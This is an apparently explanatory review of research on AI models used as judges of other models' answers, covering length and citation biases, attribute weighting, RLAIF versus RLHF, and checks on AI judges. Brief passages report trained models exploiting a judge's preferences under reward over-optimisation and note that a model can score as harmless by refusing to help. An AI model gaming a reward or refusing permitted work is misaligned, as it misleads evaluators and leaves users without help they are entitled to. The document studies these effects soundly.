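| More unique content | +4.2 / −0.2 | +11.3 / +1.1 | +13.5 / +2.8 | +18.0 / +7.2 | +9.2 / +0.7 |

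On SciArena, Llama, Gemma and Qwen clearly favoured longer answers, while people showed no reliable preference for longer or shorter ones. Human inconsistency can't explain this difference. The interval for people's length effect reaches only about +1 point, and people would have had to reverse about 45% of their choices to shrink an effect as large as Llama's to that size.

The judges' stronger preference for unique content is less certain. With a 20% reversal rate, Llama's effect would shrink from 11.3 points to 6.8, which is within the human interval of 1.0 to 7.4. Qwen's would shrink to 10.8 and still be above it.

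On ResearchQA, the result for length was reversed, with people favouring longer answers about twice as strongly as Llama or Gemma did. People also marked answers down by 10.1 points when the numbered citations in the text didn't match the reference list, while none of the AI judges showed a reliable reaction. On this dataset, visible features seem to have influenced people more than they did the AI judges.

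The ResearchQA result is also limited, because every pair compares the same two models and the analysis doesn't adjust for which model wrote which answer. If one model's answers were both longer and better, a preference for better answers would look like a preference for longer ones. The SciArena analysis adjusts for the models and uses far more comparisons, so its result for length is more reliable. But it covers only three general-purpose judges and one kind of question. The results are also correlations, so the judges may be responding to something else that longer answers tend to have.

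We also can't learn much from the analysis about whether any judge, human or AI, follows a simple rule, because a judge that prefers longer answers could also assess everything else carefully. Hou and colleagues tested only one rule that was more complicated, in which the value of varied citations depends on an answer's length. Of the ten sets of choices they fitted, only Llama's on SciArena showed a clear effect of this kind.

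### What happened when judges were told to ignore length

Hou and colleagues repeated the SciArena judgments with an added instruction not to let length influence the evaluation, and 97% to 99% of verdicts stayed the same. When they asked the judges to reason step by step, 84% to 95% stayed the same.

The paper doesn't report how much weight the judges gave length after the instruction, but a rough calculation can limit how far that weight fell. If differences in length follow a bell curve, the average pair differs by about 0.8 standard deviations. At 10 percentage points per standard deviation, removing the preference would change at least 8% of verdicts. The instruction changed at most 3%, so it removed at most slightly more than a third of the preference.

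Perhaps the judges can't easily separate length from the detail that comes with it. They may also have been discounting length already, since the original prompt listed only relevance, accuracy, clarity and the use of citations as criteria.

### Separating a lean from a stronger preference

Fitting people and judges separately leaves researchers to work out how much human inconsistency has shrunk each effect. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, put both in one statistical model, called Bridge. It gives each comparison a human score, which says how strongly people tend to favour one response, and assumes that

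AI score = β × human score + γ × feature

β measures how much the judge amplifies people's preferences, and γ measures how much a feature such as length shifts the judge's decisions beyond what those preferences would predict. In practice there can be many features, each with its own γ.

Suppose an AI judge gives the longer response an 80% chance of being better, which is a score of 1.39 on the Bradley-Terry scale. If β is 2, the judge's preferences are twice as strong as people's, so the human score is 0.69, or a 67% chance. If γ is also 0.5 and the response is one unit longer, the human score is (1.39 − 0.5) / 2, which is about 0.44, or a 61% chance.

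Random human reversals pull all human preferences towards an even split, so they mostly raise β. A reliable γ for length is better evidence that the judge and people treat length differently. Maia Polo and colleagues tested the model with six AI judges and report that it improved the judges' match with human ratings. Even the version with no features improved the predictions, so part of the gap came from how strong the judges' preferences were or how often they declared ties, not from any particular cue.

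Under the model, a judge needs correcting only where it differs from people. If both favour longer answers equally, correcting the judge for length would make it a worse stand-in. On ResearchQA, for example, this correction could have moved the judges further from the annotators.

Bridge assumes that people share one underlying score for each response, so it treats lasting differences in taste as noise. It also has no separate term for the judge's mistakes. If a judge misses a factual error that none of the chosen features captures, the model has to attribute the judge's mistake to something else.

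### Perceiving an attribute and weighing it

A judge's verdict depends on which differences between responses it detects and how much weight it gives each one. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *JudgeProfile*. They had 21 AI judges choose the better response in each of 50,013 pairs from 17 public datasets. They also asked every judge which response had more of each of 87 attributes, including wordiness, humour, empathy and factual accuracy. Asking about one attribute at a time, with each pair shown in both orders, took 182.7 million model calls.

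For each judge, they then estimated how much weight every attribute carried in its overall choices:

P(judge chooses A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)))

Each d is 1 if the judge found more of that attribute in A in both orders, −1 if it found more in B in both orders, and 0 otherwise. Each w is an attribute's weight, and b is any general lean towards A. This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the gap between the two scores calculated from attributes.

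In one case, a user wants to tell a partner company that the user's team would like to write the first draft of a contract. Response A is a long, courteous email, cut off partway in the dataset. Response B is short and businesslike. All seven human raters found A warmer and B more direct, and the six who gave an opinion on persuasiveness found A more persuasive. On all three attributes, every AI judge with a consistent opinion agreed with the human raters. But the AI judges preferred A by 15 to 6, while the people preferred B by 4 to 3.

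Different weights could produce that result from the same observations. The weights below are invented:

| Attribute | Response with more of it | First judge's weight | Second judge's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | A | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Persuasiveness | A | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Directness | B | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Total in favour of A | | 0.7 | −0.6 |
| Chance of choosing A | | 67% | 35% |

The email is weak evidence that people and AI judges weigh these attributes differently. If people preferred A as often as the AI judges did, a group of seven would still give A three votes or fewer about one time in nine. The difference is clearer in an example where a user greets the model as Obi-Wan Kenobi. One response plays along, and the other explains that it is an AI. All six people who chose a winner preferred the role-play, while the AI judges preferred the correction by 12 to 9.

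### Agreement on attributes

When two AI judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons. Cao and colleagues call this hidden consensus and conclude that judges disagree partly because they weigh attributes differently. The figure covers 19 judges and excludes two small models that chose the response shown second about 80% of the time.

The 85.9% is high partly because Cao and colleagues counted an attribute only if each judge gave the same answer in both orders, which happened for 22% of the comparisons between judges that disagreed overall. The judges gave each overall verdict only once, so inconsistent verdicts couldn't be filtered out in the same way. When Cao and colleagues used only one answer per attribute too, the advantage for attributes disappeared, with judges agreeing on 76.5% of attributes and 76.7% of overall verdicts.

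The average also combines attributes that are easy to judge with ones that are hard. Judges that chose different winners agreed 96% of the time on which response was wordier, but only 64% of the time on which was more factually accurate, where guessing would give about 50%. Their disagreements about accuracy come from perceiving it differently, so changing how much weight they give each attribute wouldn't resolve them.

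A stricter test used pairs of judges that agreed on every attribute for which both had a consistent reading, with at least 20 such attributes. They still chose different winners 14.5% of the time. The judges may have weighted the attributes differently, but random variation in their overall verdicts or an attribute missing from the list could also explain the disagreement.

Cao and colleagues also swapped weights and attribute readings between judges. The formula predicted 82.2% of a judge's verdicts on average. This fell to 79.9% with another judge's weights and to 73.9% with another judge's attribute readings. They warn that the two swaps differ in size, so we can't tell from these results which source matters more. Still, the loss of only 2.3 points from swapping weights suggests that the judges' weights often lead to the same verdict, even where the individual weights look quite different.

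The human evidence comes from only 23 cases and seven raters, who judged two or three attributes per case. In the 21 cases where AI judges had disagreed, people agreed with each other on 92.8% of attribute comparisons and 57.6% of overall choices. The human majority matched the AI majority on 54 of 55 attribute comparisons, but on only 13 of the 22 overall choices where people had a majority.

These figures show that people can also notice the same things and choose differently. They don't show how common that is, because the researchers picked cases where the differences were easy to inspect. Many of the AI majorities were 11 to 10, so a mismatch with the human majority often depended on a single model's vote.

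### Are people harder to predict?

AI judges may follow a formula, since one predicts their choices with 82% accuracy, but it isn't a simple rule. It has 87 attributes, some of which are hard to assess. Comparing AI judges with people also requires an equivalent accuracy figure for people.

Cao and colleagues' results allow a rough one. In a separate experiment, they kept each judge's attribute readings and fitted new weights to predict the labels in each dataset. Nine of the 17 datasets have human labels, and the last column below shows the average accuracy across those nine, on pairs they hadn't used to fit the weights. The middle column allows for inconsistency by assuming that people follow the formula as closely as the AI judge does but reverse 20% of their answers.

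| Judge that read the attributes | Its own verdicts predicted | Expected for people after the allowance | Human labels predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 87.0% | 72.2% | 70.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 79.5% | 67.7% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.5% | 66.5% | 64.9% |

Human labels look about 16 points less predictable than Gemma's verdicts before the allowance, but the difference is less than 2 points after it. On this evidence, people's choices may follow a weighted sum of attributes about as closely as AI judges' choices do.

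That conclusion depends on the reversal rate, which comes from only ten people in the memory study. If the rate were 10%, the expected figure for Gemma would be 79.6%, leaving a gap of 9 points. MT-Bench allows a separate check because several annotators judged the same answers. When two annotators both picked a winner, they agreed 81% of the time, as they would if each departed from a common answer about 11% of the time. At that rate, Gemma's readings should predict 79% of the human labels, and they predicted 80.3%.

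Other differences between the two fits could bias the comparison in either direction. The human weights could vary between datasets, while each judge had a single set for all of them, which gives the human fit an advantage. But the attribute readings came from AI judges, which may miss things that people notice. A judge may also call a response clearer because it already prefers it, which would make its own verdicts easier to predict. When Cao and colleagues replaced Gemma's own readings with the majority readings of all 19 judges, the accuracy of predicting its verdicts fell from 87.0% to 83.5%.

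Predicting the datasets' labels from the six most heavily weighted attributes for each dataset, instead of all 87, lowered the accuracy for four judges' readings by only 0.6 to 1.4 points. About two-thirds of the labels in that test came from people. Cao and colleagues don't report how well six attributes predict the AI judges' own verdicts, which would most directly test the claim that AI judges decide by simpler rules than people.

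Researchers could settle this by having the same people and AI judges choose between the same responses twice, a few weeks apart, and then predicting each person's and each judge's choices from the same short list of visible features. The repeated choices would show how often each one reverses a choice. Fitting a separate model to each would keep differences in taste from being mistaken for more complex rules.

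### Changing a judge's weights

Choosing new weights from a dataset's labels, without changing the language models, raised average agreement with those labels from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. This suggests that the judges often detected differences that mattered for the labels but weighted them wrongly.

The gain overstates how much people's preferences were recovered, because some labels came from AI models or from benchmarks with an official answer. The labels in one benchmark, RM-Bench, are unusually easy to predict because of style differences, and several judges rose from around 80% to nearly 100% on it. Without RM-Bench, the average gain falls from about 5.5 points to 4.0.

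Part of the gain may also come from forcing judges to choose. A tie can never match a label with a winner, and Cao and colleagues also count unreadable verdicts as errors. Before the change, Qwen3.5-4B matched only 33.7% of human choices between summaries, well below the 50% that guessing would give, so it probably left many of them undecided. The new formula always picks a side, which alone would raise the model's score.

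Gemma-4-31B, a strong judge, improved by 17.4 points on MT-Bench and 11.6 on a set of Reddit preferences, but by an average of only 0.8 points on the other seven human-labelled datasets. On those seven, either it already weighted the attributes much as people do, or the remaining disagreement came from noise and from things the attributes didn't capture.

With 256 labels per dataset, new weights beat fine-tuning, which changes the model itself, for all four judges tested. With all the training labels, fine-tuning did better for three of the four, by 1.4 to 3.5 points. The labels therefore seem to contain some patterns that a weighted sum can't express, such as conciseness mattering for a quick question but not for a request to explain something in depth.

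### Possible causes

AI judges may have learned from their training data to rely on visible cues. In Nectar, a dataset with AI labels, always choosing the response with more words matches 79% of the labels, so a model trained on them could learn that more words are better. But the same rule matches only 27% of the labels in another dataset, where the labels come from benchmark scores. What a judge learns therefore depends on which data developers train it on and how they build the pairs.

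Skywork's lack of a length preference fits this explanation, because its developers trained it specifically as a judge. But on SciArena it penalised extra citations much more than the other judges did, so that training may have replaced reliance on one cue with reliance on another. A direct test of the cause would be to train judges with and without a particular cue. Neither Hou and colleagues nor Cao and colleagues did this, so the idea that judges inherit a crowd leaning is also untested.

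Another possible cause is that judges rely on visible features because they can't check the facts. The low agreement on factual accuracy and an experiment by Hou and colleagues are both consistent with this. The experiment altered the reference lists of ResearchQA answers. Shuffling the words in titles or changing publication years reduced the judges' preference for an answer by 5.9 to 20.1 points. Attaching the wrong web addresses to the titles reduced it by only 2.0 to 4.0 points, and the effect was clear for just two of the four judges.

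However, the judges marked answers down more for wrong past years than for future ones, even though nobody can cite a paper from the future, so they weren't simply looking for impossible references. Lack of access to the sources also can't explain why they overlooked citations that didn't match the reference list, since both were in the text they received. Letting the same judges open the sources would test whether lack of access makes them give more weight to length. Hou and colleagues recommend giving judges access but didn't try it.

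A third explanation is that an AI judge applies one set of weights, while human labels mix the weights of many people. Cao and colleagues tested the claim about AI judges by estimating a judge's weights separately from each half of the data. The two estimates matched closely, with a reliability of 0.91 to 0.99 after adjusting for the smaller samples. They had too few human judgments to run the same test on individual people.

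The story study suggests that some individuals are fairly predictable. For six of its seven readers, at least one quality predicted the overall choice well. But the readers rarely agreed with each other, so a single formula fitted to all of them would have made each one look less predictable than they were.

Finally, a prompt that asks only which response is better may lead the judge to rely on a quick overall impression. Wu and Aji's second round partly supports this: GPT-4 favoured the short correct answer over a longer flawed one only when it judged accuracy alone. Cao and colleagues tested the idea more broadly by adding the six most heavily weighted attributes to the judges' instructions. Agreement with the labels rose by 1.2 to 3.0 points for the four judges tested, and the original attribute readings became 2.6 to 3.5 points worse at predicting the judges' verdicts.

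The second change could mean that the judges were following their old formula less closely, or that the instructions changed how they perceived the attributes while they still added them up in much the same way. Cao and colleagues didn't ask the judges about the attributes again under the new instructions, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

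## Training models on AI labels instead of human labels

Few studies have trained some models on human labels and others on AI labels, then had people compare the results. One study from 2023 found that AI labels worked about as well as human ones, while another from that year found that they produced about half as much improvement as human labels did.

### How a cue becomes a habit

Developers usually start with a model they have already trained on example answers. In reinforcement learning, this model writes new responses, a reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty for moving too far from the starting model helps keep the text natural.

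Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. It makes each preferred response more likely and each rejected one less likely, compared with the starting model. Both methods aim for the same result:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Here β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model can give a short or a long answer to a question, the two are equally good, and it starts by giving each half the time. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the Bradley-Terry formula gives these results:

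| Labels that favour the long answer | Gap in reward | Long answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 52% | 0.08 | 69% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 98% |

A judge that picks the longer answer only 60% of the time would therefore produce a model that almost always gives the long answer. Developers usually stop training before that point, but each training step makes long answers more likely.

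Random errors do less harm. For example, flipping a quarter of the labels at random would reduce an answer's share of them from 80% to 65%, but the fully trained model would still give that answer over 99% of the time.

This assumes an unlimited supply of labels. When labels are limited, the reward model learns accidental patterns from the errors and overrates some responses. Training rewards high-scoring responses, so it tends to favour the overrated ones. This can cause over-optimisation, in which the reward keeps rising while quality as judged by people levels off or falls.

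### AlpacaFarm's deliberate noise

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) wanted a cheap way to find out which training methods would work best with human labels. They paid crowdworkers about $3,000 to label pairs of responses to 10,000 instructions. They built 13 simulated annotators by giving varied prompts to GPT-4, ChatGPT and an older OpenAI model, Davinci003. They randomly flipped 25% of the simulated training labels to imitate human inconsistency.

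Before the flips, the simulated annotators matched the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another crowdworker. The researchers had dropped one crowdworker who agreed with GPT-4 only about half the time, which may have raised the 65% figure slightly. With the flips, agreement should fall to about 57.5%.

The noise made the simulation behave more like training on human labels. With crowdworkers' labels, the trained model's win rate rose at first as its reward increased, then fell as the reward kept increasing. The noisy simulated labels produced the same pattern, but labels from a single GPT-4 annotator did not. Someone relying on that annotator alone would have concluded that they could keep training for much longer.

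Further tests showed that flipping labels mattered more than varying the annotators. Labels from a single GPT-4 annotator produced over-optimisation when some were flipped, while unflipped labels from all 13 annotators did not. Of the flip rates tested (0%, 17.5%, 25% and 35%), 25% was the lowest that produced the effect.

Noise was therefore necessary in this simulator, but that doesn't show that random errors cause over-optimisation with human labels. Dubois and colleagues chose the noise level because it reproduced the human pattern, and systematic errors could produce a similar one. The GPT-4 result is also hard to interpret because the same annotator supplied the training labels and judged the trained models. The win rate of a model that had learned to exploit GPT-4's preferences would have kept rising even if people had begun to like its answers less.

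### What the noise cost

Dubois and colleagues also had crowdworkers compare some of the trained models' answers with Davinci003's. The trained models all started from the same version of LLaMA 7B, a small model from Meta, and used the same reinforcement learning algorithm.

| Source of training labels | Win rate with crowdworkers |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 44% |
| Crowdworkers | 55% |
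| One GPT-4 annotator | 50% |
| 13 simulated annotators with flipped labels | 43% |

Training on GPT-4's labels raised the win rate by 6 percentage points, compared with 11 for human labels. Each win rate had a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the 5-point difference is only slightly larger than chance would easily explain. Human labels may also have had an advantage because the same pool of crowdworkers supplied them and judged the results.

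The noisy labels gave no improvement. Flipping a quarter of the labels halves every preference in the data, so it takes about four times as many labels to measure a small preference equally well. By that standard, 10,000 noisy labels contain about as much information as 2,500 clean ones. The flips may not explain the whole loss, because the noisy labels also came partly from models weaker than GPT-4. Still, random errors clearly do harm when labels are limited.

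The simulator did better at its main task of ranking training methods. Its ranking of methods and existing models correlated at 0.98 with the ranking from human labels and human evaluation, or 0.94 without the existing models. A developer could therefore use it to choose a training method, then collect human labels for the final model.

### Longer answers with more mistakes

AlpacaFarm also shows that a moderate preference for longer responses in the labels can lengthen a model's answers. Crowdworkers chose the longer response 62% of the time, and simulated annotators chose it 64% of the time. The starting model's answers averaged 278 characters. The average rose to 683 characters after 40 steps of reinforcement learning on human labels, and to 638 after 20 steps on simulated labels.

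By step 80 of training, the average response length had fallen to 624 characters for the model trained on human labels but risen to 863 for the one trained on simulated labels. The simulated annotators' slightly stronger preference for length is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Dubois and colleagues also set the penalty for moving away from the starting model ten times lower with the simulated labels, which let that model change more.

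The longer answers weren't always accurate. When someone asked who made Berlin, the starting model replied that the German people had. The model trained on human labels wrote a short history that called Otto von Bismarck a mayor. The one trained on simulated labels invented ancient tribes and claimed that the Romans had renamed the city "Berlinium". People preferred the longer answers, but Dubois and colleagues weren't sure that training had improved accuracy.

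### Similar results with human and AI labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) at Google compared the two kinds of labels more directly. They trained a small version of PaLM 2, Google's language model at the time, to summarise Reddit posts, give helpful replies and give harmless replies. They took pairs of responses with human labels from existing datasets, had the largest PaLM 2 model label the same pairs, and trained one reward model on each set of labels.

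The researchers showed the AI judge each pair in both orders and averaged the two probabilities it gave, so a label might be 60–40. These labels kept some of the preference strength that a forced choice discards.

| | Summaries | Helpful replies | Harmless replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best agreement of AI labels with human labels | 78.0% | 69.1% | 72.1% |
| Accuracy of reward model trained on human labels | 79.3% | 76.0% | 72.1% |
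| Accuracy of reward model trained on AI labels | 74.2% | 67.8% | 69.7% |
| Result of RLHF | Preferred to starting model 73% of the time | 64% | 76% harmless |
| Result of RLAIF | Preferred to starting model 71% of the time | 63% | 88% harmless |

Human evaluators supplied the results in the last two rows. When they compared RLAIF and RLHF directly, they preferred RLAIF's summaries 50% of the time and its helpful replies 52% of the time. Neither figure differs significantly from an even split.

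RLAIF did better on harmlessness, where 64% of the starting model's replies were rated harmless. But evaluators rated only whether each reply was harmful, and a model can score well by refusing to help, so the result doesn't show which model people would rather use.

Models trained on AI labels (RLAIF) and human labels (RLHF) both beat the starting model partly because they wrote longer summaries, but length explains little of the difference between the two. RLAIF's summaries averaged 164 characters, RLHF's 161 and the starting model's 132. When Lee and colleagues adjusted for length, RLAIF's win rate over the starting model fell from 71% to 59% and RLHF's from 73% to 61%. With the same adjustment, RLAIF won 47% of direct comparisons with RLHF.

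Lee and colleagues measured the AI judge's 78% agreement on summaries using only pairs where the human annotators had been highly confident. Those pairs were probably easier than average. So although 78% is higher than an earlier estimate that people agreed with each other 73% to 77% of the time, it doesn't show that the judge matched people better than another person would.

### Worse labels, similar models

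The reward models trained on AI labels were less accurate than those trained on human labels on all three tasks, yet the final models they produced were about as good or better. Part of the accuracy gap exists because Lee and colleagues tested both kinds of reward model on human labels from the same source as the human training labels. A reward model trained on human labels can learn those annotators' habits, which may not help it train a better assistant.

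The judge's agreement with human labels was even less closely tied to the quality of the trained model when the smallest PaLM 2 model was the judge. It agreed with human labels on only 62.7% of summary pairs, 15 percentage points less than the large judge. People still preferred the model trained on its labels to the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the model trained on the large judge's labels. After adjusting for length, both figures were 59%.

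Averaging the two orders may have helped the small judge. On 56% of pairs, it favoured the same position in both orders, so its two verdicts contradicted each other. Averaging them gives a label close to 50–50, which has little influence on the reward model. Many of the judge's mistakes would then have produced weak labels rather than confident wrong ones.

Label quality still seemed to matter in one test. Lee and colleagues labelled the summaries using two prompts, one of which asked for detailed reasoning. The labels from that prompt agreed with human labels slightly more often (78.0% against 76.1%), and people preferred the model trained with them 59% of the time, or 55% after the adjustment for length. But the reward model trained on them was less accurate than the other one (74.2% against 77.9%). With only one pair of models, it's hard to tell whether the better labels caused the improvement.

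### Would imitation work as well?

Much of the benefit of AI labels may come from a strong model showing a weaker one what good answers look like. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) noted that open-source developers often trained models on example answers from GPT-3.5, then on preference labels from the stronger GPT-4. They asked what would happen if GPT-4 wrote the example answers instead.

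They tested this on several open models. For RLAIF, they trained each model on GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then on GPT-4's preference labels for the other 90%. This often raised the win rate by more than 10 percentage points over training on GPT-3.5's answers alone. But training on GPT-4's answers, with no preference labels, did as well or better for every model. Adding GPT-4's labels after training on its answers did not significantly improve the model they highlight.

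People usually find it easier to choose between two answers than to write one, but a language model may need less computation to write an answer, since comparing requires reading two full answers first. Replacing people with AI judges in the same training process may therefore leave some of a strong model's abilities unused.

The study didn't test human preference labels, so it doesn't show that they are unnecessary. GPT-4 both supplied the labels and judged the results, so the win rates measure how often GPT-4 preferred each trained model's answers. If GPT-4 preferred answers in its own style, this would have helped the models that imitated it. Sharma and colleagues warn against applying their conclusion to human feedback.

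Lee and colleagues' results suggest that imitation is only part of the explanation. A model may also recognise good answers more reliably than it writes them. Their small judge was the same size as the model it helped train, so it probably couldn't have written much better answers itself. In another experiment, a judge scored each new reply from 1 to 10 during reinforcement learning, without a separate reward model. For helpful replies, the judge was identical to the starting model, yet people preferred the trained version 66% of the time.

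### Adding human labels to AI labels

Lee and colleagues found no benefit from training a summary reward model on human and AI labels together. People preferred the resulting model to the starting one 71% of the time, compared with 74% when the reward model was trained on human labels alone. The difference wasn't statistically significant.

Simply combining AI and human labels may also let the AI labels dominate. Suppose 10,000 AI labels favour the longer of two equally good responses 80% of the time, while 1,000 human labels favour it 55% of the time. The combined labels favour it 78% of the time, so the human labels barely change what the reward model learns. The human labels could be more useful for measuring the AI judge's bias.

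*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes recent work that combines many biased AI labels with a few good human ones, using a method proven to be able to recover human preferences. The proof depends on assumptions about how AI and human labels are related, so it can't replace a comparison of trained models. For evidence that RLAIF can match RLHF on summaries and dialogue, the review still cites Lee and colleagues' experiments. Those experiments used short texts and small models, while today's assistants produce much longer work that people find harder to check.

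### Agreement and training in simulated movement

An experiment outside language also found that labels can differ and still produce similar results. In *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated two-legged figure to stand, walk and run. Their synthetic labeller was a script, not a language model. It scored both movements in each pair and chose the one with the higher score. Fifty people also judged each pair, and the researchers used their most common answer.

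Training on each kind of label ran for ten rounds of 100 labelled pairs. The table compares the figure's performance with that of a figure trained directly on the script's scoring formula, whose performance counts as 1. Each cell gives the result from human labels first and scripted labels second. The first row comes from a separate test in which both kinds of labeller judged the same movements.

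| Stage | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortly after one round | 0.66 / 0.54 | 0.87 / 0.69 | 1.01 / 0.96 |
| Until the final round | 0.59 / 0.60 | 0.56 / 0.54 | 0.40 / 0.42 |
| After the final round | 0.61 / 0.96 | 0.80 / 0.91 | 0.53 / 0.60 |

Until the final round, human and scripted labels led to almost the same performance on every task, even though their agreement varied considerably between tasks. From then on, scripted labels led to better performance. The Standing task had the lowest agreement and the largest gap in performance after that point, so disagreement may have mattered more by then.

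More surprisingly, after one round, human labels had trained the figure better than scripted labels, even though the scripted labels perfectly matched the formula that measured performance. The figure's early movements were mostly random, and the script picked a winner no matter how small the difference in score. People could call a tie, which may have kept meaningless differences out of the training data.

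Once the figure moved well, people apparently found the remaining differences harder to see. The figure that learned to walk from human labels was running, with both feet off the ground. The scoring may also explain some of the gap late in training, since people could have preferred a way of standing that the formula scored lower. The experiment provides no direct evidence about AI judges, but it shows that a single agreement rate can't predict how useful labels will be throughout training.

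### Keeping disagreement and degrees

Training results also depend on how developers use the labels. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender. About three people rated each response on a five-point scale for toxicity and four other qualities, and their ratings differed in about 85% of cases.

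The researchers then trained seven models with DPO on different versions of the toxicity ratings. The table shows how much each version reduced the models' average toxicity scores.

| Treatment of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Take the majority rating | 0.158 |
| Use one person's rating | 0.146 |
| Keep only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

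Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains a useful signal. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. But it also provided about three ratings per response, while the unanimous set covered only about 15% of the responses. They don't say that they equalised the amount of training data in this experiment, so having more data could explain much of the difference.

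The results for averaging help separate the two explanations. Averaging and using one person's rating both leave a single rating for each response, but averaging worked much better. It also did nearly as well as keeping every rating, even though an average can't distinguish three neutral ratings from a mix of high and low ones. The benefit may therefore come from using every rater's judgment, whether or not the training data preserve their disagreement. Metcalf and colleagues similarly found little benefit from training only on pairs with high agreement.

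The choice of scale had a smaller effect. Training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three-point ratings and 0.198 for yes-or-no ratings. All the raters used the five-point scale, and the researchers converted their ratings to the simpler scales afterwards, so the comparison shows how losing detail affects training, not how people would answer a simpler question. The yes-or-no version also left out neutral ratings, which again reduced the amount of data.

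GPT-4o mini, an AI model, scored the trained models' toxicity in both experiments. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but people might not have noticed every difference it measured.

Changing the question can matter more than simplifying the answers. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), separate ratings of two responses conflicted with a direct comparison of them 60% of the time, for both people and AI judges. Dsouza and Kovatchev found a 40% conflict rate for people. *Peering Through Preferences* also found that the choice between ratings and comparisons strongly affected how the trained models compared in evaluations.

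These findings suggest that developers should keep degrees of preference and split votes when they collect AI labels too. But AI judges may not split the way people do, as the story study showed.

### Why a panel of judges can share an error

Developers could try to improve AI labels by having several judges vote. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides a good test case. The study placed the same advertisement before a chatbot's answer, early in it, late in it or after it. People compared these versions on six questions, including which they preferred overall. The study used 258 conversations, each tested with the advertisement marked as sponsored and with it unmarked, and collected 18,576 human judgments.

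Eight AI judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then answered the same questions. Even the most consistent judges changed about a quarter of their verdicts when the versions appeared in a different order. The judges agreed little with one another, and they systematically preferred different positions for the advertisement than people did.

Ai and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model than the eight judges, on some of the human comparisons. It predicted people's answers on new conversations better than any of the judges did.

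The larger judges' low agreement suggests that many of their mistakes weren't shared. A vote among them could correct some of those mistakes, but not the shared ones. Suppose seven judges label 100 pairs. In 20 pairs, the worse response has a feature that leads all seven to choose it. In the other 80, each judge independently chooses the better response 70% of the time.

| | Right labels | Errors from the shared preference | Random errors |
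|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 56 | 20 | 24 |
| Majority of seven | 70 | 20 | 10 |

The vote raises accuracy from 56% to 70%, and adding more judges could never raise it above 80%. The vote removes only random errors, which do less harm in training, and leaves every error that would teach the model to use the feature. A developer who looked only at accuracy would overestimate how much the vote had fixed.

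The same limit applies when developers average scores. If n judges have errors of equal size, and every pair of judges has errors with correlation ρ, then

error variance of the average = error variance of one judge × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

If the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging eight judges leaves 56% of a single judge's error variance, and averaging a thousand still leaves about 50%. Eight such judges reduce the variance less than two independent ones would. Averaging would not reduce any error that shifts every judge's score by the same amount.

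Pooling AI judgments has given disappointing results in training research too. In AlpacaFarm, the majority vote of four simulated annotators disagreed with the majority of four people on 38% of pairs, while one of the best GPT-4 annotators, used alone, disagreed on 33%. Lee and colleagues had one judge write 16 explanations for each pair and averaged the resulting preferences. Agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on how much randomness they allowed. They suspect that the randomness produced worse explanations. Also, 16 answers from the same model would share most of its biases.

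Training a small judge on human labels can correct a shared bias because the labels show where people disagree with the biased judgments. But Qwen only had to compare four ad positions, so it could have gained a lot from learning which positions people usually liked and how often they declared a tie. People's preferred position moved towards the end when the ad was marked as sponsored, and a model could learn that pattern while learning little about the individual answers.

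Developers can also train a small judge on a labelled dataset, then use it to label preferences in a much larger unlabelled one, as *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) describes. To test whether Qwen's advantage carries over to training, researchers could train one assistant on Qwen's labels and another on the majority vote of the eight larger judges, then ask people which assistant places advertisements better.

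## Checking and correcting AI judges used for evaluation

Researchers who use an AI judge in an evaluation can often afford human labels for only a small part of it. They can use those labels to test whether the judge does as well as another human annotator would. They can also estimate the judge's errors and correct the win rates calculated from its labels.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

A judge's rate of agreement with people doesn't show whether the judge is good enough to replace them. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a test with a yes-or-no answer. It checks whether a judge represents a group of annotators about as well as one of the group's own members does. Researchers need at least three annotators and, in most cases, 50 to 100 items. For preference labels, they would proceed as follows:

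1. Leave one annotator out.
2. For each item that person labelled, find the share of the other annotators who gave the same label as that person, and the share who gave the same label as the judge.
3. Count how often the judge did at least as well as the person, and how often the person did at least as well as the judge. A tie counts for both.
4. Subtract an allowance from the person's result, because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues suggest 20 percentage points for experts, 15 for skilled annotators such as trained students, and 10 for crowdworkers.
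5. Use a paired t-test to check whether the judge's result is reliably above the person's reduced result. If so, the judge beats that person.
6. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of them.

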